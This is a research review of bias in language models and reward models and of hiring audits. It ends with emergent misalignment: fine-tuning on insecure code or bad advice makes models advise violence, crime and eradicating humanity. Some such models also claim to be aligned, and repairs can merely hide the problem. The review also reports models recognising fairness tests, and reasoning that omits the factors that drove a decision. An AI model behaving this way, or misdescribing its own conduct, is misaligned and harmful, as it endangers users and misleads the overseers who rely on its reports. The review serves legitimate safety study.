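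Itzhak and colleagues took two models and fine-tuned each three times on its own instruction data and three times on the other's, then measured 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two common datasets.

This suggests that a bias can be absent from a base model's answers and still depend on the base model. It doesn't show that the pretraining text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. The 32 biases include stereotyping, but most concern judgement rather than social groups.

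Two other studies compared social bias before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases like "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the tuned models did. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that tuning partly reduced gender bias, but that for Mistral and Falcon, the biases of the base and tuned versions correlated above 0.98. These findings are compatible because a high correlation means that a model is still most biased about the same things, even if its biases are smaller. If tuning halved every bias in a model, for example, the correlation would be exactly 1.

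Later training can also create most of an observed bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether cues in the prompt, such as a user's opinion, would make models abandon answers they otherwise got right. In one family of models, this happened 5.3% of the time with the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The base models' internal activations already contained a faint trace of the tendency, and alignment training made it three to five times stronger. The paper considers the objection that the tuned models had simply learned to pay more attention to prompts, but even if that is so, someone who tested only the base model would have missed the problem.

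### Reward models that prefer love or freedom

Elle's study of reward models did not settle whether their biases came from the raters or from the language models they were built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that some of these biases come from the language models.

They use a method from an earlier study by several of the same researchers. They give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This covers every possible one-token answer, so the results don't depend on which answers a model happens to generate. The earlier study compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based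 model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues extended the comparison to ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored the results using lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (individual achievement, as in "success" or "skills") or "communion" (relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

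The difference was moderate. On average, the Llama-based models' top ten answers included between three and four communion words and about two agency words. The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words, before and after instruction tuning. They also inverted the RLHF formula to calculate the reward that would turn one model into another. An answer's reward equals β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant, and any two models can serve as π₀ and π. Christian and colleagues weighted this quantity by how often the models would use each token, because otherwise tokens that neither model would ever produce dominate the results. To turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, the reward would have to favour "Freedom" above all the other 85,000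 or so tokens. "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

To find out how much human feedback it would take to remove the difference, they trained their own reward models. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same preference data and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 pairs of answers, the difference was largest at the start, shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With another dataset, they varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 to offset the difference between the two models.

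Even extensive training on preference data did not always remove the underlying model's influence. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than those built on Gemma. The gap didn't close after 100,000 training pairs, and in the 77,000-pair run it seemed, if anything, to widen. One public pair of reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this may also have preserved its leanings.

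The classifier studies suggest two reasons why the gap lasted so long. First, Christian and colleagues trained their models with low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a limited adjustment to them. Retraining all the weights might have closed the gap sooner, as it did for the yellow squares. Second, ordinary preference data probably contain few comparisons relevant to whether love is better than freedom, so little in the training contradicted what the models had already learned.

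The training runs used small models, and the method works best for very short answers, although the earlier study found similar patterns in longer ones. A preference for the word "freedom" isn't harmful in itself. But the distinction between agentic and communal language is relevant to stereotypes, because recommendation letters tend to describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. Christian and colleagues did not test whether reward models treat men and women differently.

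Their results still matter for RLHF because they mean that pretraining affects the reward as well as the starting model. Xiao and colleagues' method for matching a reward model's preferences more closely would therefore also reproduce whatever the reward model inherited from pretraining.

### Bias that direct questions miss

Developers can ask an assistant what it thinks of a group and train it until its answers are acceptable. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such training changes how a model treats someone whose race it has to infer. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where researchers play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues used text instead, pairing tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when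 I wake up", with translations into standard American English. They also used unpaired tweets, with similar results. They asked models what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

The models associated African American English with words like "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

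To see what human feedback changed, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with RLHF. They rated the adjectives each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| How the model learned about the person | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| The prompt contained only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the second row was too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback "exacerbates" the discrepancy between models' open statements and their associations with a dialect. The discrepancy did grow, but because the open statements improved while the prejudice against the dialect stayed about the same.

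They attribute this to the feedback data, which contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The same result follows from the RLHF formula, since answers that earn equal rewards keep their original odds. Feedback could even worsen the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English and were about 4% less accurate on it.

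In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test of implicit associations. They gave a model a list of words and told it to put a name, such as "Ben" or "Julia", next to each. The score is the share of stereotypically male words assigned to Ben plus the share of stereotypically female words assigned to Julia, minus 1. If 80% of the male words go to Ben and 70% of the female words go to Julia, the score is 0.5. A model that assigns names at random scores about 0. GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard benchmarks but did on this test.

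These scores are harder to interpret than decisions about defendants. The test forces a choice between two names for words that have nothing to do with either, and a model that has learned the stereotype may use it because the task provides no other basis for choosing. A person who chose the same way wouldn't necessarily discriminate when hiring. However, *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Bai and colleagues found that the scores predicted the models' decisions.

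### Newer tests

The newest model that Hofmann and colleagues tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so their percentages describe older models. Later studies have found the same kinds of bias in newer models, but there seem to be no published retests of the strongest models of late 2026.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked models directly, but in the word test the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", regardless of language. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test of Bai and colleagues with and without a reasoning step before the answer, and found that reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not all. Reasoning doesn't change the weights, so a lower score can't mean that the association is gone from the model.

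*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model for dialect bias. The models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, scoring each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. When rating one tweet at a time, the models favoured standard English on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. When they were given both versions together, the differences generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than one who asks it to score each applicant separately.

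Some of the difference may reflect informal spelling rather than prejudice. The models rated the tweets, not their writers, and some of the largest differences were in ratings of articulation and incoherence. A model might rate any informally spelled tweet worse on those traits. Ratings of determination, which has less to do with how a tweet is written, showed almost no difference.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. When the tweets were shown side by side, this increased the bias in two of the three models. The researchers present this as contrary to the earlier finding that models are more positive when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues had asked models for their opinions of African Americans, a question that developers expect and train for. A dialect label on a tweet is a less familiar prompt, so the models may have learned to be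 careful only when asked about African Americans directly.

Finally, the researchers tried to train the bias away. They fine-tuned the Llama model to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version, which supplies the counterexamples that ordinary feedback lacks. They again used low-rank adaptation, and they trained only on tweets that the model had scored one at a time. The difference in scores shrank for about half the traits and grew for others, and the results were less consistent when the model compared two tweets directly.

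## How alignment training changed hiring decisions

Hiring offers the clearest test of whether language models mirror society, because economists have spent decades measuring how human employers treat different groups. In paired audits, they send employers pairs of fictitious applications that match in everything relevant but differ in one signal of group membership, usually the name. If employers contact applicants from one group more often, the signal caused the difference. Researchers can run the same test on a language model by asking it to judge the applications.

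### What human employers do

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9%.

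Most of the companies discriminated mildly and a few did so heavily. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied this design as closely as they could. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for one candidate at a time. In a second test, they compared men's names with women's. The table shows half of the models.

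| Model | Released | Said yes (race test) | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
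| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | No clear gap | 0.53 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

None of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of those results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The gaps are small. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap, gave both candidates in a pair the same answer 85% of the time.

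GPT-3.5-turbo's gap looks almost identical to the human one partly by coincidence. Whether the model was more or less biased than people depends on which ratio one uses. Because it accepted nearly everyone, White names got only about 2% more acceptances than Black names, compared with 9% among human employers. But Black names got about a quarter more rejections, compared with 3% among employers.

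The claim that older models favoured White men also rests on this one model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models of roughly the same age, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. Across all of them, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés. Gao and colleagues themselves mention a 2023 study that found no detectable bias by race or gender. So the evidence for what recent models do is much stronger than the evidence that they reversed an earlier pattern.

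Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for White applicants from their pretraining data, and that later alignment training first reversed it and then began to remove it. They didn't test any base models, however. GPT-3.5 had also been through RLHF, so alignment training could explain why it differs from its successors only if the training itself changed.

### The same models before and after alignment training

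Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested nine base models and 20 models that had been through alignment training. They generated candidates for 177 occupations from public data on the American labour market, with realistic variation in education, experience, grades and skills. Each résumé explicitly stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices, each between two résumés from candidates with different qualifications.

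Since the two candidates in a pair differed in several ways at once, the researchers had to separate the influences statistically. They fitted the equation

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β · (difference in group) + w · (difference in qualifications),

with a separate β for gender, race and disability and a separate weight w for each qualification. β is the log ratio of the rates at which a model would choose two candidates who differed only in that characteristic. For women it was 0.119 in the aligned models. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, these models chose a woman 13% more often than an otherwise identical man, which in a choice between two people means 53% to 47%. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. Every aligned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates.

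Wang and colleagues take their human baseline mainly from a review of 169 paired audits from several countries, in which Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than White ones, disabled applicants got 41% fewer than non-disabled ones, and women got 4% more than men. By that standard, the models reversed racial discrimination and greatly reduced discrimination against disabled people. But Kline and colleagues found a penalty of only 9% for Black applicants at large American companies, and the models' preference for Black candidates is about as large as that. The comparison with human employers is also loose because an employer can call back both applicants in a pair, whereas these models had to reject one.

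Ten of the aligned models had a base version that the researchers could also test. In these pairs, alignment training raised the advantage for women and for Black candidates about fivefold and made the penalty for disability two and a half times as large.

### Did training add a preference or make the models decisive?

The matched pairs show that alignment training changed the decisions, since the two versions of a model share an architecture and most or all of their pretraining. But they don't show that the training created the models' preferences, because the base models chose nearly at random. Education, experience, grades and skills together explained almost none of their choices, and choices that random can't reveal much of a preference for women or for competence.

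Suppose a base model guesses at random three-quarters of the time and otherwise chooses exactly as its aligned version does. Every effect in the base model would then be about a quarter as large as in the aligned version. Training that only stopped the guessing would make every effect four times as large without adding any new preference. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 would do the same.

If this is all that happened, alignment training should have multiplied the effects of gender, race and disability by about the same factor as the effects of qualifications. Wang and colleagues published coefficients for the matched pairs, which allow a rough check.

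| Effect on the log odds of selection | Base models | After alignment training | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Having a disability | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
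| Having the technology skills in demand | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

The models' greater decisiveness after alignment training would account for most of the increased advantage for women and Black candidates. Being a woman had the same effect as 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 after alignment training. The effect of being Black rose from 0.9 to 1.0 years. The estimates for base models are too imprecise to say whether these small increases are real.

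On this measure, the disability penalty shrank, from the equivalent of 1.6 years of education before alignment training to 0.9 years afterwards. Wang and colleagues say that alignment training worsened the penalty by 152%, and a disabled candidate's chance of beating an identical rival did fall, from 49.1% to 47.8%. But everything else came to affect the models' decisions even more. If training had multiplied every effect by four, the penalty would have been about 0.14 instead of 0.087. So besides making the models more decisive, training may have shifted them slightly in favour of all three groups, most clearly disabled candidates.

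The base models also leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates before any alignment training. This fits poorly with the idea that pretraining supplies society's prejudices and alignment training reverses them. It also fits poorly with a simple version of the reproduction view, under which the models should favour White candidates as employers do. One possible explanation is that the models picked up norms about fair hiring from their pretraining text as well as employers' habits. Recent base models may also have been trained on a good deal of text written by chatbots.

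A better test would be to add worked examples to the base models' prompts until those models responded to qualifications as strongly as the aligned models do. If the base models then showed the same gaps between groups as the aligned models, alignment training would have revealed a preference that was already there. If the base models' gaps were still smaller, alignment training would have added the preference.

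### What the alignment data contain about disability

Wang and colleagues think disabled candidates fare worst because alignment data rarely deal with them. They could check this only for the Olmo 3 family of models, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published all of its training data. They used language models to classify about 110,000 examples from the safety part of the fine-tuning data. Human judgements agreed with a sample of these classifications at least 98% of the time.

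Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, almost as often as race (5.1%) and gender (5.8%). The difference was larger in examples about how people perceive or treat the group, where disability was 33% less common than race and 22% less common than gender. In examples that advocated the group's equal standing, disability was 40% less common than race and 34% less common than gender.

The researchers also measured how far changing one candidate's label, for instance from "no disability" to "disability", moved the internal state of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model towards choosing that candidate. At the last layer, alignment training had made the effect of being a woman or being Black more positive and the effect of being disabled more negative. This again compares a decisive model with an indecisive one, so the difference could arise even if training taught the model nothing new about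 disability.

The scarcity of examples about disability is a plausible explanation, because Salman and colleagues' classifiers and GPT-3.5 also kept biases that their later training data did not address. But the Olmo evidence is a correlation across three groups in one family of models, and nobody has retrained a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrinks. The scarcity may also have less to explain, because the penalty shrank relative to qualifications. The main question is why the base models penalized disability to begin with.

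The penalty is also larger for people at the start of their careers. The aligned models chose disabled candidates about 11% less often than others when résumés listed no work experience, compared with 7% less often when they listed some. The researchers compare this with statistical discrimination, in which an employer who lacks information about a person relies on beliefs about that person's group.

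### Hired more often, paid less

The preference for women does not extend to pay. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked their seven models what salary to offer, all but GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average, though they generally rated women as more qualified. The overall gap was under three cents on the dollar. In the worst case, Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men in consulting, even though the prompt told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion.

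Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the same on a larger scale. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

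Besides having different names and pronouns, the men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic", because people tend to describe men and women that way. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording on 300 résumés, a man's name and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models in the recruiter's role, but for only one of four in the expert's. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

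GPT-4o-mini favours women by nearly two points when it decides whom to call, but favours men by an average of $899 when it estimates their pay. It may be answering the salary question partly as a forecast of what employers pay, and it was trained on text reporting that women earn less. Alignment training may also have included many examples about fair hiring and few about fair salaries, in which case the RLHF formula would leave the pretrained model's salary probabilities in place. Neither explanation is certain, and the first doesn't fit Gerszberg and colleagues' question very well, since they asked the model to make an offer rather than a forecast.

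### How the context changes the gap

Early audits of language models used short, bare prompts, and several found that a sentence forbidding discrimination was enough to remove any bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this and then added details a real employer might include. They named a company, gave its location and pasted in the culture description from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt still contained an instruction against bias.

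The gaps in interview rates were close to zero with the bare prompt. Adding Meta's company description led GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to select Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates, and widened Mistral's gap from 2 points to 11. Removing every phrase about diversity from the description made little difference. Asking the leading models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

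The models' written reasoning did not show that race or gender affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it mentioned neither in any of its explanations.

To check that the models were using race and gender, Karvonen and Marks edited their internal activations. They averaged a model's activations over text about Black people and over text about White people, and used the difference as a direction representing race. As the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction. They did the same for gender. This brought every gap below 2.5 points in the open models they could edit. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's, so the models had probably been inferring race from the college.

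The direction of the bias may depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that open models favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and penalized them when it used the language of "cultural fit". This conflicts with the consistent direction Karvonen and Marks found, although the two studies changed different parts of the prompt.

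### Overcorrection, intended norm or artefact?

Many researchers think models prefer Black and female candidates because developers trained them not to discriminate against certain groups and overcorrected. The best argument for this explanation is that models from eight companies show the same preference, and those that favour Black names also tend to favour women, as one would expect if a single kind of training caused both. RLHF could have magnified a slight preference of this kind from either the raters or the reward model's own pretraining.

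Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, call this "over-alignment". They built pairs of résumés in which either one candidate was clearly better qualified or both were equally qualified, and let the models decline to choose. When equally qualified candidates' race and gender were explicit, the models wrongly preferred White men 14% of the time and members of the other groups 24% of the time on average. When one candidate was better, the models made mistakes in favour of each group at similar rates. This counts against Castleman and colleagues' suggestion that demographic signals may be overriding qualifications, and the preference seems to act mainly as a tie-breaker.

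They also suspect that models choose between equally qualified candidates because developers train them to give decisive answers. For software jobs, Llama 3.1 8B recognized only 18% of equally qualified pairs as equal, while Llama 3.3 70B recognized 96%. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the smaller model had the largest race gap and the larger one had none. GPT-5 was nearly even-handed in Castleman and colleagues' forced choices, so developers may be correcting the overcorrection. However, Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, and all the models they tested favoured women.

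Someone could instead defend the preference as an intended norm, or at least a reasonable one. If employers discriminate against Black applicants, a Black candidate with the same record as a White one has probably overcome more to get it, and may be more able. In line with this argument, Wang and colleagues found that the aligned models gave candidates from all three disadvantaged groups more credit for the same general skills, and gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same experience. The researchers leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate. They also point out that norms about race and gender centre on equal treatment, whereas disability law asks employers to accommodate differences. The choice between equal treatment and accommodation matters for fairness measures too.

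But the preference survived an explicit instruction to ignore race and gender in Karvonen and Marks's tests, which makes it hard to call intended. The examples that Wang and colleagues counted in Olmo's data advocated equal standing, not preferential treatment. American law does not support this defence either. Kline and colleagues explain that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race or sex influence the decision to make contact has nominally violated the Civil Rights Act, whatever the motive. Applicants are already suing Workday over its screening software in a proposed class action. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge let the claims under California law proceed, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company has since asked the court not to certify the class.

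The remaining possibility is that the gaps are largely an artefact of how researchers run their audits. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) makes the best case for this, using newer models than the other studies, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rate, accept or rank applicants for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

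The format of the audit mattered at least as much as the names. Candidates listed first in a ranking gained about a tenth of a place, an effect comparable to or larger than that of any group. When the models were given the same application under four names, they always ranked the four as equal. When asked later what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications as equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties aren't proof of a hidden preference. A change of wording also seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by a third of a point, until Vohra and Ravikiran noticed that the two groups had been given different applications.

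Gao and colleagues' results are hard to attribute to models recognizing that they were being tested, because the models saw one ordinary application at a time and had nothing to compare it with. This is a more serious concern for Wang and colleagues' results, because their résumés stated each candidate's race and disability status. If models favoured Black and female candidates only to pass an obvious test, a more realistic prompt should have reduced the gap, but Karvonen and Marks found that it widened it.

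Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is also limited because they used short prompts with no company description, much like the bare prompts under which Karvonen and Marks's models had looked fair. The newest models may be even-handed under an employer's real prompt too, but an audit with bare prompts can't establish that.

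## Does narrow training change only narrow behaviour?

A classifier that flags toxic comments labels each one "toxic" or "not toxic". Even bad training can't make it recommend robbing a bank, because those labels are its only possible outputs. For a model like this, it is true almost by definition that training on a narrow task changes only how the model does that task. It also seems safe to assume that anyone who reads the training data will know what the model will learn.

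A language model fine-tuned on one task can still answer questions about other subjects, using the same weights. Researchers have to measure whether the fine-tuning changes those answers.

### Insecure code and the security class

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; later version in *Nature*, January 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount some of the results: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity.

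Most of the model's answers were not misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

Training on code does not have this effect by itself. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained copies of four models on secure and insecure code and had another model rate the alignment of their answers from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 93 before training, 96 after secure code and 68 after insecure code. Secure code did lower the scores of two Qwen models, in one case from 93 to 82, so fine-tuning of any kind can do some damage. Insecure code lowered their scores much further.

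Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the assistant wrote the same vulnerable code, but the user had asked for it for a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Both datasets train the model to write nearly identical text, so this control is almost exactly the test of framing that separates copying from selection, and the result favours selection.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the request could matter so much. Suppose that before fine-tuning the odds are 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is malicious rather than obliging. If the user didn't ask for a security hole, an obliging assistant might write one 5% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds by ten, so they are even after three examples and 1,000 to 1 after six. If the user did ask for the hole, both assistants would supply it equally often,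 so the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000 however many examples there were. On the persona selection account, real training has a similar effect, although it doesn't carry out this calculation.

The control has not given the same result in every model. When Nadaf trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on the same two datasets, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the classroom version 4.5% to 8.0%, so any difference was the opposite of the one expected. A finer measure did show the expected difference: the first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the classroom version, by about 7% of the movement the two had in common. Nadaf also cites a 2026 study in which the whole effect largely failed to appear in open models. The evidence that framing matters is therefore strongest for GPT-4o and much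 weaker for small open models, in which insecure code has little effect anyway.

### A persona inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what had changed inside the model. They first showed that training on data other than code could have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money fast, a model trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

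Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers instead of writing bad answers for it to learn from. A reward is one number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something the model already represented. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

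To identify that something, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million components, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, then added each one to the original GPT-4o and subtracted it from the misaligned models. Ten had a strong effect both when added and when subtracted. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

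Their explanation resembles the persona selection account. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a bad character that the model learned in pretraining, because this makes those answers more likely and so lowers the loss. Other behaviour linked to that character gets stronger too.

The researchers found the feature by comparing models before and after the misalignment appeared, so it might be a trace that the training left behind. Nadaf avoided this problem in July 2026 by extracting a persona before training anything. The method gives a model the same response twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as careful. Since the response is identical, the difference in the model's activations reflects who is supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this in four unrelated fields and found that the differences lay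 largely along the same few directions.

The researchers then trained the model on bad advice, removing these directions from its activations throughout. Separately, they added the directions to a model that had not been trained on bad advice.

| Model | Answers judged misaligned |
|---|---|
| Trained on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Trained on bad advice with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Trained on bad advice with random directions removed | 27.5% |
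| No bad advice, persona directions added at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that something already in the model can cause broad misalignment. It is less clear what the removal took away. The model trained without the persona directions also stopped giving bad advice in the original field, even though the training was meant to teach it to do so. It may have lost the ability to play any bad character. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, about a third of the misalignment went away, so a trained model may also express misalignment through something other than these directions.

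Nadaf also worked with a single model that had already been through alignment training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether pretraining created the persona or alignment training sharpened it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides indirect evidence from four models whose pretraining data differed in how it portrayed AI. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. If the relevant characters come from pretraining, many evidently remain after bad portrayals of AI are removed.

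The misalignment appears easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, four examples at a time, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. But Domingues and colleagues cite work in which such repairs only hid the problem. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained the right cue. GPT-3.5's prejudice against African American English was similarly hidden.

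### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If bad data made the assistant's character misaligned, we would expect it to be misaligned consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned the model on six bad datasets, asked it 350 questions to see how harmful its answers were, and then had it choose whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted it better.

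As expected, models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although two of these three were among the most harmful of all. When asked each question ten times, the model trained on legal data gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions.

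Researchers also showed each model pairs of answers and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful.

The persona account is compatible with this result, since a villain might lie about being one. But that leaves unexplained why training on bad legal advice produces a model that lies about being a villain, while training on bad medical advice produces one that admits it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the model represents how it behaves and how it describes itself separately, and that some datasets change only the behaviour. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for these two things in the model's activations were nearly at right angles. Whichever explanation is right, asking a fine-tuned model whether it is safe is a poor test.

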